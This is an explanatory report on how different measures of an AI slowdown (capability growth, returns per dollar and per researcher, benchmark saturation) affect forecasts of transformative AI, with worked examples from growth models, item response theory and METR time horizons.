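# Which measures of an AI slowdown matter for forecasting transformative AI

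## Four things people mean by an AI slowdown

An AI slowdown is a fall in the pace of AI progress. Journalists and researchers have announced one every year since 2024, but they have meant different things by it. Some mean that the best AI systems are improving more slowly than before. Others mean that each additional dollar buys a smaller improvement, that each researcher finds less, or that scores on a well-known test have stopped rising. These four quantities have different units, and one can fall while another holds steady or rises, so anyone forecasting when AI will change the world has to ask which one a headline refers to.

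### What the forecasts are about

The usual target of long-range AI forecasts is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Readers tended to picture a much smaller change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution" and charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show how large a change he meant. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than those that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

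Economists prefer to define transformative AI by a numerical threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets it at growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and more machines do not account for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that other forecasters use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because these thresholds differ, two people who agree on every fact about the technology can still give different dates for transformative AI.

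A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when such a milestone arrives. Open Philanthropy's 2016 timeline gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Because the start of an industrial revolution is hard to date, many forecasters pick a nearby milestone that is easier to recognise. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, based on three months of evidence.

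The choice of milestone can matter far more than that. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, but some of it is real, because a capability first exists inside a company, then spreads into products, and only later affects productivity and jobs. A slowdown in AI research affects the first stage directly and the others only indirectly.

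### Inputs, scales and rates

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, or to test a research idea. Laboratories use it at several stages of a language model's development and use. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running the finished model. More compute helps here too, since a model often does better when it works through a problem at length before answering. Gains from adding compute to pretraining can therefore stop while gains from adding it elsewhere continue.

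Because these quantities grow so much, people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 1,000 to 100,000 is two orders of magnitude. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same distance, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A quantity that grows by a fixed factor each year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a steepening curve on an ordinary one, so the same data can look steady or explosive depending on the scale.

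It also helps to distinguish a level, a rate of growth and a change in that rate. For example, the evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A horizon of two hours is a level, and the time the horizon takes to double measures its rate of growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. That is a change in the rate, an acceleration of roughly 50% over the historical pace. A slowdown in the strict sense would be a doubling time that gets longer.

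Yet in the same post, Greenblatt also writes that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, and that this had not happened. Progress was faster than before but slower than those arguments had suggested. The futurist Ramez Naam makes a similar complaint about later data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026), under the heading "AI Improvement is Much, Much Slower than Forecast". If he is right, people who relied on those forecasts should move their dates later. But progress can fall short of a forecast whether it is slowing down, holding steady or speeding up.

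### The four claims

Absolute capability growth is how fast the best systems improve per year on a fixed scale, regardless of cost. Most people think of this when they hear of a slowdown. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Wilkins wrote in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, "Progress is slowing ..." The article drew on disappointment with a single release and on Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI. Greenblatt, writing after the same release, used a trend across many models and found the opposite. The trend is better evidence about the rate of progress than the reception of one product, though it covers little besides software tasks.

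Returns per dollar are the capability gained for each further dollar spent. Claims that these returns had collapsed were circulating by late 2024, when Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024) relayed reports of diminishing returns at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two years later, Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) ran under a headline claiming that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more compute and data, "is running out of road". The expert panel behind the AI100 report wrote that fresh high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", but this concerns the financial return on AI, and a laboratory could make rapid technical progress at a loss for years.

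The price of an existing capability is a third, separate dollar figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. So last year's capabilities can get much cheaper even as the next improvement at the frontier gets much more expensive.

Returns per researcher are the progress produced by each unit of research labour. The plainest statement of this kind of slowdown is a pair of headings in Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*: "Progress Gets Harder; Ideas Get Harder to Find", about researchers, and "Keeping Up the Pace Takes Exponentially More Resources", about money. In the second heading, Naam allows that the pace is being kept up. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the same theme, gives an example from post-training, the stages that come after pretraining,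 where more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, states, "Evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined. Flat test scores can therefore result from fast progress as well as from stalled progress. The AI Index reports a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, and at that rate any test would reach its ceiling within a few years.

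### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory triples its spending and doubles its research staff every year. Its best model gains ten points a year on a capability index with no upper limit. The staff's favourite test is scored out of 100%. The numbers are made up and chosen to be easy to divide.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the year | $100m | $300m | $900m |
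| Researchers | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Capability index at year's end | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Points gained in the year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Points per $100m spent | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Points per researcher | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Favourite test at year's end | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Capability growth at this laboratory has not changed, but three correctly calculated measures show a slowdown. Returns per dollar fall by two thirds each year, and each researcher contributes half as much as the year before. The gain in test scores shrinks from ten percentage points to five, and at most five more points remain.

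The model's test results show a slowdown only because people chart the share of questions it got right. The share it got wrong halved each year, from 20% to 10% to 5%. Percentage changes in the index are meaningless because an index of this kind has no natural zero. Using them would create a fourth apparent slowdown, since a ten-point gain is a 9.1% rise from 110 but an 8.3% rise from 120.

How can growth hold steady while returns fall so fast? In the table every tripling of annual spending goes with ten more points:

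index = 110 + 10 × log₃(spending ÷ $100m)

The logarithm to base 3 counts triplings. These logarithmic returns diminish steeply, because each tripling costs three times as much as the last. But the laboratory's spending also triples every year, so it gains ten points a year. Logarithmic returns on exponentially growing inputs give steady progress. Altman's essay describes real AI in much the same way, with a model's intelligence roughly equal to the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Altman presents this as good news, while Naam sees the need for exponentially more resources as a reason for doubt, but they largely agree on the shape of the curve.

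This laboratory would slow down if its inputs grew more slowly. If spending rose by half each year instead of tripling, the same formula would give capability growth of 3.7 points a year, almost two thirds less than before. Spending would still rise exponentially, and returns per dollar would fall less steeply, so the accountant's chart would look healthier even though capability was growing more slowly.

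A steady gain in points may not have steady consequences, either. Altman claims that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He gives no figures, but the general worry is sound, because a ten-point gain that takes a model from a useful assistant to a full replacement for an engineer matters more than the ten-point gain before it.

### Would it change the date, or the danger?

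The test for each measure in the rest of this report is how much a different reading of it would change the expected date of transformative AI or the danger before it arrives.

If transformative AI arrives at 200 points, the invented laboratory will reach it seven years after the end of the table, growing at ten points a year. Halving capability growth would make that fourteen years, so this measure directly affects the date. Once the index is known, a score of 93% instead of 95% on the favourite test doesn't change the date. The fall in returns per dollar from 3.3 points to 1.1 doesn't change it either as long as spending keeps tripling every year, but by year ten the laboratory would need about $2 trillion. If it can't raise that much and spending grows by only 50% a year from year four onward, the wait increases from seven years to nineteen. Falling returns per dollar therefore affect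 the date through the budget, and a forecaster needs a view on the budget before predicting the date. Staffing poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because the laboratory would need some 51,000 researchers by year ten unless AI can take over part of the work.

All of this depends on the stipulated milestone of 200. If the milestone were 250, the wait would be five years longer without any slowdown. The late-2024 essay *AI is Racing Forward* makes this point with a speedboat crossing the Pacific, whose arrival depends on the width of the ocean as well as the boat's speed. Nobody knows very well how far away the milestone is, so even a precise measure of the rate of progress can leave a wide range of possible dates. The AI Futures forecasters, who had used time horizons to forecast when their Automated Coder milestone would arrive, conceded in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that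 it is unclear what horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does.

A slowdown can delay transformative AI much more than it delays dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of general intelligence could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. Suppose that in the invented case a model can break into hospital networks at 140 points. On the original path, that happens at the end of year four. The budget squeeze delays it by about 1.7 years, but delays transformative AI by twelve years.

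The danger also depends on how abruptly capabilities arrive, and returns per researcher may affect this more than they affect the date. If AI systems come to do the research themselves, the supply of research labour could multiply very quickly, and the effect on progress would depend on how fast the benefit of each extra unit declines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows, enough in its model for progress to feed on itself and produce dramatically better systems within months. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is to sustain itself. Forecasters who disagree on this could still name the same year for the automation of AI research, but they would expect people to have different amounts of time afterwards to notice a dangerous system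 and respond.

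## What growth models say sets the date

Growth economists model new ideas as the output of research. Researchers are the main input, and each discovery tends to take more work than the last. Several groups have recently applied such models to AI, where the ideas are better algorithms and the inputs include compute as well as people. Nobody knows the parameters well, but the algebra still shows which kinds of slowdown would postpone transformative AI and which would barely change the date.

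### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute stopped growing at its recent pace. Their model has five quantities:

- Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability, in minutes.
- C is training compute.
- E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas.
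- A is algorithmic efficiency, a multiplier on training compute. If A doubles, a laboratory can get the same model from half the compute.
- t is time in years.

They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is A multiplied by C:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve. Economists call it an ideas production function, and this version goes back to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

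dA/dt = δ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps. Doubling experimental compute doubles progress if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for example because some experiments duplicate others. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant research effort would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, that percentage shrinks as A rises.

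Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = δ × E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose experimental compute grows by a constant factor every year. If A^β grows more slowly than E^λ, the right-hand side rises and progress speeds up. If A^β grows faster, progress slows down. Efficiency therefore settles at the pace where the two grow equally fast. Writing g for annual growth on a logarithmic scale, that means β × g_A = λ × g_E, or:

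g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

The ratio λ/β has its own letter, r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input.

To get back to the horizon, let γ be the percentage by which Y rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the horizon grows at γ × (g_C + g_A). If a laboratory splits its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the rate of the total, and:

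g_Y = γ × (1 + r) × g_compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which under this model could only happen if γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute, so if γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points (R² of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, leaving the largest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised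 the R² to 0.949.

This is decent evidence about F over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it comes from only two families, and the team inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores. It isn't evidence about the ideas production function. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, which they acknowledge is contestable. Two straight lines can't confirm that assumption, because research staff was also growing, and anything else that grew steadily over those years would fit just as well.

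Their forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. Growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. On that path, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability on those tasks, the delay is seven years.

The dates are outdated. They extend a trend in which the horizon doubles every seven months, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR's later figures show a doubling every 131 days since 2023. This faster growth would bring both dates forward. It is also a problem for the model, in which horizon growth should speed up by 60% only if compute growth does the same or if one of the supposed constants has changed. The gap between the two paths is more useful than either date because it shows how much a forecast can depend on one company's budget.

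### A milestone three orders of magnitude away

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, close to the historical rates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Suppose also that some milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ, about 0.45, that increase would make the time horizon about 23 times longer, roughly the step from a working day to a working month.

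A fivefold increase is 0.70 orders of magnitude and a threefold increase is 0.48. Effective compute therefore grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, and the milestone is about 2.5 years away.

Halving the growth of compute on the logarithmic scale means that compute rises by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times, a year. The wait then depends on where better algorithms come from. If they come from a growing number of people, efficiency still triples every year and the wait is 3.6 years. If they come from experiments alone, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, efficiency growth soon halves as well and the wait is 5.1 years.

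The truth is probably in between. An appendix to the same paper adds researchers to the model, so the research input becomes E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is the weight on their labour. With α at about 0.67, an estimate for OpenAI, and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, the team calculates that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same α and staff growth, the milestone in the example is 4.4 years away.

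| | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Years to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 5× | 3× | 2.5 |
| Compute growth halves, efficiency growth holds | 2.2× | 3× | 3.6 |
| Compute growth halves, researchers keep multiplying | 2.2× | 2.1× | 4.4 |
| Compute and efficiency growth both halve | 2.2× | 1.7× | 5.1 |

Labour has two thirds of the weight but changes the result little because compute grows much faster than staff. Compute also enters the model twice, through experiments and through the training run itself, so a slowdown in compute holds back progress even if researchers are the more valuable input.

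The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. If compute and efficiency growth both halve two years from now, a milestone three orders of magnitude away is delayed by only about half a year, because most of the growth it needs will already have happened. A milestone six orders of magnitude away is delayed by about three years. This is why Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays for longer tasks and for higher reliability. When they also let γ fall as compute rises, which the flattening in their data might suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. So a forecaster who expects transformative AI in the late 2030s has to account for a compute slowdown expected in 2028, while one who expects it soon can mostly ignore it.

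### Falling returns and steady progress

The equation for efficiency's growth rate divides by A^β, so each unit of research effort adds a smaller percentage as algorithms improve, and sustaining progress requires growing effort. The invented laboratory showed the same pattern, making steady gains with a staff that doubled every year.

A fall in output per researcher doesn't measure how hard ideas are to find. When progress is steady, output per researcher falls exactly as fast as research input grows, whatever the values of λ and β. Estimating r requires dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. A field with r = 2 and a field with r = 0.5 can have the same decline in output per researcher, even though efficiency doubles four times as often in the first.

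Steady exponential progress ends if the inputs stop growing. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research effort freezes when efficiency is tripling every year. From then on, efficiency improves by the same absolute amount each year. After five years it is about 6.5 times its starting level, compared with 243 times if effort had kept tripling every year. Progress would continue, but on a logarithmic chart it would look like a sharp slowdown.

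As long as people do the research, a forecaster hardly needs to know r. The formula for horizon growth includes r in the factor 1 + r, which is already part of the historical ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues just multiply that ratio by the future growth of compute.

### When AI does the research

Everything changes if AI systems become able to do the research themselves, because the labour supply then depends on A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the standard derivation. Let K be the compute available for running AI researchers, and let A now measure how efficiently they run. The supply of research labour is K × A. Putting this in place of E in the ideas production function and dividing by A gives:

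(dA/dt) ÷ A = δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

With human researchers, A had a negative exponent, so progress slowed unless something else grew. Here the exponent is λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate, even if the number of chips never changes. That is the condition r > 1. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

Forethought illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress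 speeds up only when the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of a doubling.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Efficiency can still improve a lot when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, efficiency improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and with the same first doubling, the whole infinite series would finish in less than three months.

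Nobody expects capability to become literally infinite. Ord objects that real feedback loops run in rounds, because someone has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with its successor. If each round takes some minimum time, only a finite number fit into a year, and capability can't become infinite however large the gain per round. It can still grow faster than exponentially. Forethought replies that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could make training three times faster and the next model ten times larger. That would shorten the rounds for a while, though hardly to zero. For forecasting, r > 1 means that progress accelerates for a period, but how long this lasts and how far capability rises depend on limits that the equation leaves out.

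Published central estimates of r mostly fall between 0.8 and 4, so they don't settle whether r exceeds the threshold of 1. Tadepalli argues that a single r isn't enough. In the simple model, enough copies of a weak AI can replace any researcher, which would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Each has its own version of r, and both have to exceed 1, because the remaining human tasks limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same compute has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

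In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions hold in 49% of draws, a figure he says is not a probability. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws, which is a more robust finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. The capability side appears to meet its condition easily, mainly because he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that humans still have to do. He bases this estimate on the lengths of METR's test tasks, which may not resemble the mix of work inside a laboratory, so the capability result is less reliable than it seems.

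### Before full automation

The loop can matter even if AI automates only part of research, and Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this case. They multiply the return to research (r), the proportional increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute.

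They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

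Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

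This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the gain was spread evenly. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point and the condition would already hold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising. Their evidence doesn't establish that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but the average of the past two years is a poor guide to the next year.

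Growth models also describe ways an acceleration could start and then stop. AI may be good at improving some algorithms but poor at improving others, which then limit the whole system. Some improvements also have limited room. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest. A brief acceleration like this might bring a milestone forward by a year without leading to an explosion.

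### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If experiments are the scarce input, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Many models leave out this constraint. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets aside compute and data bottlenecks for simplicity, and Tadepalli considers only the compute that runs AI researchers. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, by contrast, experimental compute is the only input, so extra AI labour can't speed anything up. Their paper therefore isn't evidence against a software-driven explosion, because it rules one out by assumption.

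The objection has force because past software improvements came while hardware was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in estimates of r may have come from their larger experiments. Forethought accepts this and lowers its best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done. In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending, and poor performance on one task greatly reduces the total. If infinitely capable AI did a quarter of the tasks that humans now do, research would go at most four times as fast. If it did 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times. The slow tasks that remain are the bottleneck, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few.

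The same formula applies to AI experiments. Suppose experiments take half of a laboratory's research budget and AI can't make them any more productive. Unlimited AI labour would speed up research at most fourfold, even if the laboratory spent all the money it saved on more experiments. If it couldn't buy more chips, the limit would be lower.

Forethought disputes the premise that AI can't make experiments more productive. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Small runs can stand in for large ones; OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could also choose better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. Some research, such as work on prompts and on the software around a model, needs little compute.

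These replies are strongest if small experiments remain informative. If a useful test needs, for example, 1% of the compute of a frontier training run, the number of tests a laboratory can run depends on how many chips it has relative to the size of its largest run. If both are fixed, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that also points to a compute limit, namely that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available training compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that laboratories had good reason to look for algorithms that work at scale, because they were scaling. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms.

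In a separate paper summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but the results were inconclusive. A better test would give research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and compute, but it would be expensive. Until a laboratory tries it, the bottleneck is a good reason to lower one's estimate of r and widen the range around it, but not to put r confidently below 1.

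### Growth of inputs first, then r

While people still do most of the research, the growth of inputs has the largest effect on the date. In the example, halving the growth of compute and efficiency lengthens the wait from 2.5 years to 5.1. Growth in compute also depends partly on AI, since better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. A forecast of compute is therefore partly a forecast of how much customers and investors will pay. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their fullest model.

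The value of r is secondary. It has little effect on when AI takes over the research, but it determines whether the doublings that follow lengthen to months or shorten to days.

The level of returns matters much less. Suppose research suddenly becomes half as productive (δ halves) while research effort keeps tripling every year. If λ and β both equal 1, efficiency ends up at about half the level it would otherwise have reached, then grows as fast as before. This delays the milestone in the example by about three months. News that researchers are finding half as much as before should therefore move a forecast by months, unless it also leads funders to spend less.

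## Benchmark saturation: when a flat score is a limit of the test

Growth models treat capability as a known number, but researchers have to estimate it from test scores, and nearly every test has a maximum score. The maximum on the invented laboratory's favourite test made steady progress look like a slowdown.

### Why scores flatten

Exam designers use item response theory to separate the ability of whoever takes a test from the difficulty of its questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the two-parameter version to a set of mathematics benchmarks. In this version the chance of a correct answer is:

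σ(a(θ − b))

- θ is the ability of the test-taker, here an AI model.
- b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.
- a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

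Suppose a = 1 and every question on a test is equally hard. A model whose ability matches the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73%. The same extra unit raises a model that scores 95% only to 98%, even though the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor, about 2.7, in both cases.

The table follows a model that gains one unit of ability every year and takes two tests, with difficulties of 0 and 4.

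| Year | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 73% |

Someone who watched only the easy test would report a slowdown from year 2 on, while someone who watched only the hard test would report an acceleration until year 4. Both would be wrong, so a score that flattens near the ceiling is no reason to lengthen or shorten a timeline.

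A score that flattens at 40% deserves more attention than one that flattens near the test's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. They define a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and as stagnated when those models bunch together lower down. Stagnation might mean that models have stopped improving at the task, but noisy scoring or a badly built test can also produce it.

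However, their count of saturated benchmarks doesn't separate the two cases, because their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical noise in that gap and ignores how high the scores are. Their figure of "nearly half" is also uncertain, because the noise estimate is a judgement call. They treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. With 1,000 questions and best and fifth-best scores of 95% and 93%, the index is 0.89, above the 0.7 at which they count a benchmark as saturated. If all 1,000 questions were counted, it would be 0.03. They report that this change barely alters the ranking of the benchmarks but leaves only 18% of them in the same category.

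### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the ceiling by combining tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They apply the same S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steeper when its questions are all about equally hard. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing those scores. It does not use dates or compute.

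An example with three models shows how the linking works. Both slopes are 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0. An old model takes only the easy test and scores 73%, so its capability is 1. A middle model scores 95% on the easy test, which puts its capability at about 3. It scores 27% on the hard test, which puts its capability one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty must be about 4. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is about 5. The new model is about four units ahead of the old one, although they took no test in common.

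In this example, both models' capability estimates depend on the middle model's score of 95%. Had it scored 97%, its capability would have been estimated at 3.5 and the new model's at 5.5. On a 100-question test, two more correct answers would raise both estimates by that half unit. The real index has many overlapping links, and Ho and colleagues drop any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They have more trouble with the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet, and think the fit probably overestimates how hard these are.

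### What the common scale can't repair

Some questions have wrong answer keys. If 5% of a test's questions do, a flawless model scores about 95%, and a fit that assumes scores can reach 100% will show progress stopping there. Epoch AI corrected for this in one of its indices, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, by rescaling each score between the guessing score and the highest attainable score. The correction can be large. On a four-option test where guessing earns 25% and the true ceiling is 95%, a rise from 90% to 94% looks like 0.55 units of ability before the correction and 1.7 after. But it requires knowing the ceiling. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, had checks that rejected working solutions.

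Contamination has the opposite effect. If test questions leak into the training data, scores rise without any gain in ability, and the rise appears in the fit as a gain in capability. Keeping questions private is meant to prevent this, but Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones. This is weak evidence, because only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private.

Laboratories can also train models for the kind of task a test contains without seeing its questions. METR pointed out in its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that any task a program can grade can serve as a training environment for reinforcement learning. Test makers who don't want to overestimate real-world performance therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories do, which is hard. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted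 on SWE-bench Verified and lower than it predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A single index averages over such differences. If the whole industry concentrates on the skills that benchmarks cover, the index will rise faster than general ability.

The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That choice stretches or shifts the whole scale evenly, so it can't make steady growth look like a slowdown. The choice of an S-shaped curve could have that effect, because another curve might stretch the top of the scale more than the bottom.

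Time horizons, which measure AI ability in hours of human work, can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model improved steadily, its time horizon would rise quickly up to about 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

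### METR runs out of hard tasks

METR uses a formula closely related to those above. In its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, the chance that a model completes a task is σ(β(log h − log t)). Here t is the time the task takes a person, used as a proxy for difficulty, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope fitted separately for each model. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails.

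Tasks of the second kind became scarce. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. METR's January 2026 revision expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty, lowering the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. They also changed the results for existing models, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which helped shorten the measured doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

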